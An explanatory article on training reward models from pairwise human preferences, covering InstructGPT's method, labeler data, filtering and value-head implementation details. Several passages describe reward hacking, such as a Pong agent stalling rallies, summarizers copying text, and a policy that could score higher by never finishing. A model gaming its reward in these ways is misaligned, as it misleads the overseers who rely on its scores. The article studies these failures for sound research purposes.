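# Training a scalar reward model on pairwise preferences: the InstructGPT method and its failure modes

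## What a reward model is and where it fits in training

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and a candidate answer and returns a single number estimating how well people would like the answer. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of answers. They then use its scores to pick the best of several answers, or to train a chatbot to write better ones, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it to make InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models created by further training GPT-3 to follow instructions. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method, with slight changes to the data collection, according to its launch announcement, quoted in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

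### The basic terms

A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. It produces text by drawing one token, adding it to the end and repeating. The input text is the prompt, *x*, and the model's reply is the completion, *y*. The probability of a whole completion is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a language model is also a probability distribution over all the completions it might give to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, written π(*y* | *x*), and "policy" here always means the language model that writes the completions.

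A language model trained only on web text continues its prompt, often without answering it. In Lambert's example, such a model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" Developers usually fix this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. The result is called the SFT model.

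*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that the imitation objective doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from harmless ones, such as a different choice of synonym. It also pushes the model to copy the weak examples along with the good ones. Imitation provides no signal about which of the model's own answers are better, and the reward model supplies one.

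### Why people compare answers, and why a network learns the score

The easiest training signal to use would be a formula, but for many tasks nobody can write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple formula over the robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour that satisfies the formula without doing what the person wanted.

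Text has the same problem. ROUGE is a standard formula that grades a summary by its word overlap with a human-written one. When Stiennon and colleagues gave people pairs of summaries from ordinary supervised models, ROUGE agreed with the human choice about 57% of the time. On pairs of better summaries, from a model trained on human feedback, ROUGE's agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance, while their learned reward models still agreed 62% of the time.

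So people have to judge. They could give each answer a mark out of ten, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained numbers, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful. Christiano and colleagues likewise found consistent comparisons much easier to get from people than consistent scores. They also ran a test that took human inconsistency out of the picture, in which a program that knew the true score supplied either exact scores or comparisons. On simulated robots the comparisons worked much better, probably because the scale of the true scores varied so much. On Atari games neither format won consistently. The argument for comparisons is therefore mainly an argument about people. (InstructGPT's labelers did give marks from 1 to 7 as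 well, but the reward model trained on their rankings.)

People cannot judge everything the policy writes during training because there is too much of it. Each InstructGPT reinforcement learning run used 256,000 completions to about 31,000 different prompts. At a minute each, one person would need more than 4,000 hours to read them, and would have to start again for a second run. The reading can't be done in advance either, because the policy's completions change as it trains. Ziegler and colleagues had 5,000 human judgements for some of their tasks and trained the policy on two million completions, or 400 for each judgement. A reward model learns from a small number of judgements and scores a very large number of answers, so it has to generalise.

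### The three steps, with one prompt

"List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" is one of the sample prompts that Ouyang and colleagues wrote to resemble their customers' requests. It can illustrate the whole process, with invented answers and scores.

**Demonstrations.** A labeler receives the prompt and writes a good answer, such as five short suggestions. OpenAI gathered demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model can answer the career question, and its answers vary because it samples its tokens. Suppose one completion, A, gives five concrete ideas with a sentence on each, and another, B, has two paragraphs on why people tire of their jobs, followed by three ideas.

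A labeler compares two completions of the same prompt, A and B, and prefers A, which makes A the chosen completion and B the rejected one. (InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine completions at a time.) Such preferences, over about 33,000 prompts, are the reward model's training data. It is a language model with the layer that produced token probabilities replaced by a small layer that outputs one number, the score. Training pushes the score of A above the score of B.

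If the reward model scores response A at 1.3 and response B at −0.4, the gap is 1.7. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual assumption about how scores relate to choices, that gap means a labeler has about an 85% chance of picking A. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A single score has no such meaning, because adding ten to every score would leave every predicted choice the same. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

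**Reinforcement learning.** From this stage on, nobody reads the answers. The SFT model becomes the starting policy, and a training program gives it prompts that have no human labels. If the career question comes up again and the policy writes an answer like A, the reward model returns a high score and the program adjusts the policy to make similar answers slightly more probable. An answer like B gets a low score and becomes less probable. After thousands of these adjustments, the policy produces answers that score well, including some unlike anything a labeler saw. The reward model scores those too, whether or not it has a good basis for doing so.

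Developers can repeat the last two steps, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and training a new reward model on them. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons used answers from supervised models, and some used answers from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

### Using the score, and how it can differ from the goal

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without changing the policy. It draws *n* completions to the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no further training, but each answer takes *n* completions' worth of computation.

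InstructGPT's third step used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples completions from the policy and raises the probability of those that score better than expected. PPO limits how much any one update can change the policy, which keeps training stable.

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the SFT model it started as. It is the average of log π(*y* | *x*) − log π_SFT(*y* | *x*) over completions that the trained policy generates, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the two models give every completion the same probability, and it grows as the trained policy assigns more probability to completions that the SFT model would rarely generate. InstructGPT's training subtracted a penalty based on this quantity from the reward to keep the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained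 on.

That penalty is needed because the score doesn't exactly match what people want. The proxy reward is the learned score that training pushes up. The gold reward is the standard that the score is meant to approximate, such as the verdict of a careful reader who knows what the user wanted. In the career example, A's proxy reward is 1.3, and its gold reward is whatever the person with the stale career would think of it. A policy's proxy reward can rise while its gold reward falls.

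In ordinary use nobody can compute the gold reward in bulk, which makes the difference hard to study. Researchers therefore choose a gold reward that they can compute. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, replaced the human labeler with a program that rates the sentiment of product reviews. They trained a reward model on 20,000 to 60,000 of the program's choices, then used that model to train a policy. On the program's own rating, this policy did nearly as well as one trained on that rating directly. The result is encouraging about the learning step but less informative about people, who are less consistent than a program and may not be choosing by the standard the researchers had in mind.

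### From simulated robots to general instructions

Learning from human ratings and rankings was already an established line of research in 2017, but mostly on small problems and often with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled it up to deep neural networks. Their labelers watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. With 700 such choices, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The Atari results were less consistent, and the system trained on human labels never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which no scoring formula existed, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Overall, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did.

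Those experiments also produced an early example of a learned reward failing as a proxy. When the reward model was trained only on clips from the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes avoided losing points without trying to win any, which led to endless rallies.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first had an agent imitate expert demonstrations, then used a reward model to improve on the imitation. They started with demonstrations because an agent that begins by acting at random produces clips too similar for a person's choices between them to convey much information. InstructGPT later followed the same order.

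Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019. Their policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and the reward model started from the same pretrained network, so it did not have to learn English from the comparisons. They also added the KL penalty, following earlier work on dialogue systems. For continuing a passage in a given style, such as a cheerful one, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the tuned model to the untuned one 86% of the time. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", copying whole sentences from the source. The labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, possibly because some labelers checked accuracy by looking for copied text. The researchers were not convinced that these preferences measured what they cared about.

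Stiennon and colleagues treated that as a problem with the data, and many of their changes in 2020 concerned how they worked with labelers. They trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often labelers and researchers agreed. They collected 64,832 comparisons in large batches and asked labelers to choose between two summaries, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had asked for the best of four. The policy and the reward model both started from a model already fine-tuned on summaries. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They also showed that optimizing the reward model's score too far made the summaries worse.

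By comparison, Ouyang and colleagues changed little in the training method, but they widened the range of tasks from one kind of text to whatever OpenAI's customers typed in, including stories, brainstorming, questions, rewriting and a little code. They used models of up to 175 billion parameters, and labelers preferred the results to GPT-3's by a wide margin. The gold reward, however, was much harder to define. An Atari game has a true score, and the summarization researchers could write down what they meant by a good summary. For general instructions, Ouyang and colleagues describe their target as the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and say explicitly that it is not "human values" in any broader sense.

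Training recipes have since expanded on this core method. Lambert describes current practice as supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. The leading models go through many rounds. The order varies. For its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek did most of the reinforcement learning on checkable problems and used preference reward models only in the last stage, for general requests. Some 2026 recipes train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. Preference training is now used mainly for tone, format and other qualities that a program can't check.

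## Collecting comparisons of model outputs

A reward model learns only from the comparisons in its training data, so the prompts, the models that answer them and the people who compare the answers largely determine what it will later reward.

### How OpenAI collected InstructGPT's comparisons

The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts. Customers typed 26,584 into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, and labelers wrote the other 6,623. OpenAI needed the labelers' prompts to get started, because users of plain GPT-3 rarely phrased their requests as instructions. To stop heavy users from dominating the dataset, Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from each user and removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt. Nearly half of the prompts asked for open-ended writing, and over 96% of the data was in English.

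About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, did the labeling. Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged toxic or otherwise sensitive text, ranked several answers to the same prompt and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average mark of 6 out of 7 on the written replies. They kept the team small so that they could talk to everyone on it, but this limited the range of people represented. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

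Before ranking a prompt's four to nine completions, a labeler rated each one and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The instructions encouraged ties between completions of similar quality. A ranking of *K* completions contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 pairs for four completions and 36 for nine, so the whole set held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped the ties. Dropping them left the reward model with no training examples of two equally good answers.

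These labelers agreed with each other on which completion was better 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors and kept its labels out of the training data. These held-out labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, although they had taken no screening test. The test selected people who agreed with the researchers, which needn't make them agree more with each other. Both figures are far above the 50% expected from random choice, but far enough below 100% to limit a reward model's measured accuracy on such data.

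The forty labelers could still have shared unusual preferences. To check, Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The scores therefore generalized well to new labelers, at least to ones recruited and instructed in the same way. The data is much less informative about any single prompt, because most comparisons had only one labeler to limit cost, which makes it impossible to distinguish a difference of opinion from a mistake.

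### Putting helpfulness first

Labelers need a rule for comparing answers when one is better in some respects and worse in others. When producing training data, InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers said this was what they really cared about.

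Suppose a user asks for a persuasive letter with some made-up statistics. One completion supplies the letter with invented figures, and the other declines to invent any. The labeler will probably choose the first under the training rule and the second under the evaluation rule. The training data records which completion won, but not the rule behind the choice. After enough pairs in which the compliant completion wins, the reward model scores compliance higher than refusal. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy more compliant.

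InstructGPT accordingly follows instructions in most cases, even when this could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps their models' greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, the InstructGPT models wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. The two rules mostly agree on ordinary requests, since a false answer is seldom helpful, and training did improve truthfulness on these requests. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

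OpenAI adopted the training rule because rewarding refusals means deciding what to refuse, which differs between a therapy service and a researcher generating toxic text to train a filter. A model rewarded for refusing may also overgeneralise and turn down innocent requests. But the labels would reflect a decision about refusals under any rule. In a smaller example of instructions shaping the labels, labelers were also told to reward humility about uncertain claims, and OpenAI suspects this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin.

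### Which models write the answers

The natural answers to compare are those from the policy that the reward model will later score, since it has to distinguish between them. Early in a project, though, that policy may be weak, and its answers may all fail in the same way. Answers from other models add variety, including good answers that the policy can't yet write.

Variety also carries a risk, because if one answer always comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one, a reward model can get the training pairs right by recognising the strong model's style. To try to prevent this, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) drew four models at random for each prompt from a pool of 17 when they built *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, a large public preference dataset. The pool included several sizes of the same model family. A 7-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model from one family write in a similar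 style but at different levels of quality, so style alone is a poor guide to which answer wins.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, varied the candidate answers while holding the rest of the method fixed. They got the best results from mixing the policy's own answers with other models' answers, and from using pairs that were good overall and differed moderately, by two or three points on a scale from 0 to 9. Larger gaps make the comparison trivial, and smaller ones make the label unreliable. However, they did not train a reward model. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on the pairs themselves, so it is only a reasonable guess that the result applies to scalar reward models.

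### What to ask of each labeler

Long rankings yield more information per answer read. Splitting nine answers into separate pairs gives four comparisons, with one answer left over, while ranking all nine gives 36. Those 36 are not independent, because a labeler who puts A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. A strict ranking of nine answers picks one of 362,880 possible orders, so it carries at most 18.5 bits of information, whereas 36 independent choices could carry 36 bits. The ranking can still provide more than four times as much information as the four separate pairs, if the labeler can keep nine answers in mind. Pairs are easier to judge, though, and let labelers cover more prompts with the same amount of reading.

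Collecting more prompts is usually better than collecting more replies per prompt if a new prompt takes little extra time. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound for a related problem, how to divide compute between prompts and sampled completions. If a new prompt and a completion take equal compute, the bound strongly favours more prompts. If a new prompt takes much more, the best number of completions per prompt rises roughly with the two-thirds power of the ratio of prompt compute to completion compute. The result is about sampling during policy training, not labeling, but a labeler's time is similarly split between reading prompts and comparing replies. Half of InstructGPT's reward-model prompts were under 65 tokens long, and reading one takes seconds. After reading a long conversation, a labeler might as well compare several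 replies to it.

The same money can also pay for more opinions on each pair. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) showed labelers only two answers per prompt but had three to five people judge each pair. They kept the three judgements that agreed best and threw out the pair if even those were far apart. The remaining agreement was very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), though filtering out disagreement is bound to raise that number. The filtering also removes pairs on which reasonable people differ, and the reward model will have to score such pairs in use.

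Labelers can indicate how strongly they prefer an answer as well as which one they prefer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, which had no tie and so forced labelers to choose a side. Lambert says that in practice almost everyone then reduces these ratings to chosen and rejected. The ordinary pairwise loss does not use preference strength, but strength still helps in finding near-ties to discard.

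The strength of a preference is harder to interpret than its direction because people use scales differently. HelpSteer3's scale ran from −3 to 3. Labelers from one vendor mostly gave firm judgements, near −2 or 2, while those from another gave scores clustered around the middle. The second vendor's prompts may have been easier, or its staff may have been more cautious, and Wang and colleagues can't tell which. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning from preference strength, includes experiments that group comparisons by annotator, so the method doesn't have to assume that one person's "clear" preference means the same as another's. The data for these experiments came from a set of 10,461 comparisons with four annotations each. Few preference datasets record enough about each annotator to allow this grouping.

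### People or AI models as labelers

The UltraFeedback dataset (Cui et al., 2023) showed open-source developers that they could do without their own human labelers. It has 63,967 prompts with four completions each. GPT-4 read all four completions of a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with written reasons. Comparing the scores produced 340,025 pairs, nearly three times the 118,263 in Anthropic's human-labeled helpfulness set.

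The researchers then tested whether a reward model trained on GPT-4's judgments could predict human preferences. Trained on UltraFeedback alone, their 13-billion-parameter model picked the human-preferred answer 66.8% of the time on average across four human-labelled test sets. Adding human-labelled training data raised the average to 71.0%. Nearly all of that gain came on the three test sets whose corresponding training data had been added. On the fourth, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, which the model had not trained on, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 65.2%. The AI labels had captured much of what people's preferences have in common, and the human labels mainly added preferences specific to particular groups of labelers.

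Wang and colleagues argue for using human labelers, particularly specialists. They point out that a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels inherits GPT-4's errors, and that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. They hired people with relevant degrees for science questions and people who had worked as software engineers for code. Labelers could use web search but not language models. Wang and colleagues also observe that OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the strongest models, were still hiring human specialists in 2025.

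The best way to prompt an AI labeler is also unsettled. People find it easier to compare answers than to score them, but He et al. got better results when their AI judge scored answers one at a time. When Llama-3.1-70B did this with a short instruction, the policies trained on its scores averaged 43.5 on their benchmarks. The average was 41.5 when it scored two answers side by side, and 40.3 when it also had detailed guidelines. Cui et al. had recommended detailed criteria and scoring all the answers together, which made the reward model more accurate in their tests. The two groups used different judges and measured different things, so a developer should try both formats on a small sample that people have also labelled.

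For some prompts, nobody has to judge the outputs. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a correct solution is preferred to a wrong one. For instructions that a program can check, such as "respond in all lowercase", Lambert describes sampling one completion with the instruction in the prompt and one without it, then labeling the first as chosen.

### Filtering 40 million pairs

By 2025, tens of millions of preference pairs were available online, most of them labelled by AI models and of unknown quality. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Using more of this data did not help much on its own. A reward model trained on nearly all the popular public sets together averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, while one trained on the best single set averaged 69.4.

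Their remedy combined a little human work with a lot of machine work. In the first stage, people carefully labelled a small set of pairs. The researchers trained a reward model, tested it on that set, and searched the unchecked pool for pairs similar to the ones it got wrong. Language models then labelled these new pairs, with the most similar human-labelled examples in their prompt. Repeating this loop eight times produced about a million pairs. The second stage was automatic. The researchers trained a separate "gold" reward model on the human-checked labels alone and kept a pair if its original label agreed with the gold model and with at least one other automatic judge. This left 26 million pairs.

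An experiment on an earlier version shows what the filtering gained in the first stage, as average benchmark scores for reward models trained on the same pool in four ways:

| Training data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pairs | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by people and models | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

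The last row means that many discarded pairs were usable but had the wrong answer marked as the winner. People who checked a sample of the labels reversed in the second stage agreed with the reversal 92% of the time. The final 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the 26 million pairs, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8.

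Human labels improved the model much more when labelers had guidelines and tools. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when labelers also had a written guideline for each pair, and 3.2 points when they could also check claims with search engines and language models. Fewer than 20 people did this work over about nine months. They labeled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, or roughly 100,000 in total, at $0.10 to $0.70 a pair.

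Liu and colleagues also relabelled their human-checked pairs by several methods. On objective questions, language models alone matched the original labels 75% of the time, people without AI tools 81%, and models guided by similar human-labelled examples 93%. On subjective questions, the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%. The original labellers had themselves used AI tools, which favours the combined method in this test. The labelling models date from 2025 or earlier. Today's models are much better at checking facts and code, so the gap on objective questions has probably narrowed. It is less clear that stronger models are better at predicting what a particular group of people likes.

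### Why comparisons go stale

Careful filtering improves the labels on old answers, but the policy's answers change during training. In the first comparisons for the career prompt, answers with five concrete ideas beat answers with three, and the reward model learns to score them higher. After some training, every answer the policy gives has five concrete ideas, so the old comparisons no longer help determine which is better. The new answers may differ in whether the ideas suit someone who can't afford to quit, and perhaps no labeler ever compared two answers on that. Testing the reward model on pairs held back from the original data won't reveal the problem, since those pairs contain the old kind of answer too.

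The remedy is to sample answers from the current policy, label them and update the reward model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compared schedules for doing this. The offline version collected every comparison from the starting model. The periodic version sampled new answers after every 25,600 comparisons and retrained on the old and new data together. The online version updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. The periodic and online versions both did much better than the offline one with the same number of labels.

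The best version also chose which answers to compare. For each prompt, it sampled 16 answers from the current policy, had 100 small scoring heads predict the outcome of every possible pair, and requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, it skipped the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and chose "positive" and "Neutral." instead. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched offline training with 200,000. This tenfold reduction reflects the combined effect of fresh answers, pair selection and a more stable training rule. The labels also came from a simulated person, a larger reward model whose choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and real labelers fit that model less well. The paper also reports a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but that figure is an extrapolation.

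*AERO* (2026) describes a cheaper way to keep labels up to date. It also samples candidates from the latest policy, but it sends a pair to the expensive labeler only if several reward models disagree about it. Otherwise, the preference they agree on becomes the label for training the policy. *AERO* never trains the reward models on these automatic labels, because doing so would make the models more confident in their own mistakes.

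A reward model trained on a broad enough fixed dataset can improve a policy without fresh comparisons. Liu and colleagues used their finished reward model to train a version of Llama-3.1-8B, and its average score on four chat benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 40.9, even though the comparisons came from a public pool of other models' answers. They did not test adding fresh comparisons, so it is unknown how much more the policy would have improved with them.

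Updating after every 64 comparisons is rarely practical with human labelers. Lambert describes a typical contract for human data as one that costs around $500,000 and delivers the data in several batches, with much of the early data thrown away while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. Developers who depend on such contracts therefore collect new comparisons in rounds, and it makes sense to settle the instructions on cheap early answers and save most of the labelling budget for the later policies.

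## Turning a language model into a scorer

To build a network that can learn from the comparisons, developers take a language model, which already encodes a great deal about the meaning of a text, and change its last layer so that it outputs a score.

### Replacing the output layer

A language model has two parts, a backbone and an unembedding matrix, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines formally. The backbone, usually a transformer, takes a sequence of tokens and produces a list of numbers at each position, called the hidden state, **h**. The unembedding matrix has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the hidden state gives a raw score for that token, and the softmax function turns these scores into next-token probabilities.

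To make a reward model, developers remove the unembedding matrix and put a single row of weights, **w**, in its place:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = **w** · **h**_last + *b*

Here **h**_last is the hidden state at the last token of the completion, and *b* is a constant called the bias. No softmax follows, so the score can be any number, positive or negative. The new layer is called the value head. Ouyang and colleagues made this change to GPT-3, and *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models to judge cultural propriety, uses the same formula.

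The new head is tiny compared with the unembedding matrix it replaces. In the Hugging Face Transformers library's default configuration for Meta's original LLaMA model, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the unembedding matrix holds about 131 million weights. The new head has 4,096 weights and one bias, in a network of roughly 7 billion parameters.

The head only computes a weighted sum of the final hidden state. If nothing in that state tracks whether a piece of career advice is useful, no choice of 4,096 weights can make the score reflect it. The backbone has to compute nearly everything the score depends on, so training usually adjusts the backbone along with the head, as it did in *CRISP*.

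The head starts with random weights. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's summarization system from scratch and documented implementation choices that appeared in the original code but not in the paper. They drew each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√(*d* + 1), where *d* is the width of the hidden state. For a width of 4,096, that is about 1/64. If the hidden state's values are around 1 in size, the initial scores will be too, whatever the width.

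Some reward models have more elaborate heads. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) uses two layers with a nonlinear function between them, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, has to handle heads that score several qualities separately. According to Lambert, a single linear layer is still the default.

### One forward pass

Scoring a completion takes four steps:

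1. Join the prompt and the completion, add an end-of-sequence token, and split the text into tokens.
2. Run the backbone once over the whole sequence, which gives a hidden state for every token. The model generates no text.
3. Take the hidden state at the last real token.
4. Multiply each of its numbers by the matching weight in the head, add up the results, and add the bias.

With a hidden state of four numbers, the arithmetic fits on a line. Suppose the head's weights are (0.5, −1.0, 0.2, 0.8) and its bias is 0.1. For completion A, the career answer with five concrete ideas, let the final hidden state be (1.0, −0.4, 0.5, 0.25). The score is

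0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3.

For completion B, let it be (0.2, 0.6, −1.0, 0.25). The score is

0.1 − 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.4.

The gap is 1.7, and 1.0 of it comes from the second number in the hidden state. The fourth number is the same for both completions, so it contributes nothing to the gap.

The bias only moves the zero point of the scores, so developers can set it after training. The shared scoring class in the Transformers library (Hugging Face, 2025) leaves the bias out, and so does the GPT-2 version in vLLM, a program for running models efficiently.

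### Why the score comes from the last token

In a left-to-right language model, the hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. If completions A and B both open with "Here are", their hidden states at those two words are identical. Only the hidden state at the last token depends on the whole completion.

The end-of-sequence token is a convenient place to take the score because every finished completion has one. Training also applies the loss only at that position, so the head's output anywhere else has no defined meaning. Huang and colleagues printed the output at every token of one summary, using a 1-billion-parameter reward model. It was −4.87 at the first token, −1.83 at the last word, 0.24 at the question mark after it, and 0.65 at the end token. The outputs before the end token were mostly negative in every reward model they examined, but those outputs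 don't measure the quality of the unfinished summary.

### Scoring at the wrong token

Programs process completions in batches, adding padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all rows are the same length. A program that reads the score at the last position in each row will score the shorter completions from padding. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, the library's GPT-2 scoring class uses the last non-padding token, but uses the last position if no padding token is defined. The newer shared class stops with an error if it gets a batch when no padding token is defined.

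Padding on the left causes a different mistake. Developers pad prompts on the left when generating text, so that the model continues from the end of the prompt. The sample code in Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the online RLHF book, finds the last token by counting the real tokens, which works only if the padding is on the right. If a row has four padding tokens followed by six real ones, the code counts six and picks the token in the sixth position, which is the second real token instead of the last.

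Hugging Face's library had this bug. *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* (Rocketknight1, 2025) corrected it across most of the library. *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* (Sun, 2026) corrected it in one remaining model and describes the result of the bug as "silently wrong logits and loss".

A padding bug produces no error message, so the way to catch it is to score a completion alone and then again in a batch with longer ones. The two scores should be almost identical. When Huang and colleagues switched between left and right padding with correct code, their 6.9-billion-parameter model's scores changed by 0.0005 on average.

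Many developers also reuse the end-of-sequence token as padding because some models, such as GPT-2, have no padding token. Hugging Face's shared class identifies padding by its token ID, so it skips the real end token too and scores the token before it. The summary above would have scored 0.24 instead of 0.65. This matters when the training and scoring code find the last token differently, but does little harm if the same thing happened throughout training, since the model then learned to score at that position.

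### Missing end tokens and mismatched templates

A completion that hits the length limit has no end token. Huang and colleagues call its reward undefined and give it a fixed score of −1, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses −10. The number matters because finished completions can score below −1. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave the SFT model's finished summary −3.4 and the human-written one −1.7. With a fixed score of −1, a policy writing summaries like those would score better by never finishing. A growing share of completions that run to the limit is a sign of this problem.

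Truncating a long prompt and completion to fit the model's maximum input can also remove the end token. InstructGPT avoided this by limiting prompts and completions to about 1,000 tokens each, so that together they fit within the models' 2,000-token maximum.

Chat models add another source of error. Their text passes through a chat template, which puts special markers around each turn to show who is speaking and where the turn ends. A reward model needs the same template in use as in training. *Poolwise* (2026) measured what happens without the end marker, using the margin by which a completion scores higher with its own prompt than with a random one:

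| Reward model | Margin with end marker | Margin without it |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 3.16 | 0.51 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 2.77 | 0.10 |
| URM, 8B | 3.25 | 0.28 |
| Tulu 3, 8B | 1.09 | 0.52 |
| DPA-Mistral, 7B | 3.37 | 3.37 |

Removing one template marker made the small Skywork model's score almost independent of whether the completion answered the question. The Mistral model was unaffected, so a developer can't assume that a template error will be obvious or that it will affect every model equally.

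The text can also begin with two start-of-sequence tokens, because some templates insert one and the tokeniser then adds another. Skywork removed the token from its 2024 models' templates for this reason, and the example code for Liu and colleagues' later models strips out any duplicate. Printing the token numbers for one example and comparing them with those of a training example will expose most of these faults.

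Even the wording around the text can change the result. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on material unlike ordinary chat. On one part of the test they scored between 0.417 and 0.585, around chance. The same models scored between 0.693 and 0.787 when given an instruction that matched the task. A reward model that scores poorly on a subject may simply be getting its input in an unfamiliar form.

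### Reward models, value functions and verifiers

Three kinds of network have a small head that outputs one number, and people often confuse them. A reward model scores a finished completion. PPO's value function predicts, at every token, how much reward is still to come. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) describes verifiers built for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. These verifiers estimate after every token whether the solution will turn out correct.

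| | Reward model | PPO value function | GSM8K verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | One score per completion | Expected future reward at each token | Probability of a correct answer at each token |
| Learns from | Pairs with a preferred completion | Rewards the current policy receives | Solutions marked right or wrong |
| During policy training | Usually fixed | Updated continually | Not part of the original method |

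Suppose the policy has written two of its five career ideas, and the value function predicts that the finished answer might score 0.8. If the policy later gets better at writing the remaining three, the prediction for the same two ideas should go up, but the reward model's score for a given finished answer stays the same.

The reward model and the value function are easy to confuse because Ouyang and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, started the value function as a copy of the reward model. The copy's outputs at tokens before the last one are meaningless at first, and it has to learn useful ones during PPO. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) proposes training the reward model so that its output partway through a completion predicts the final score. One network could then do both jobs, but its predictions would be for completions like those in its training data, and the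 policy's completions change as it trains.

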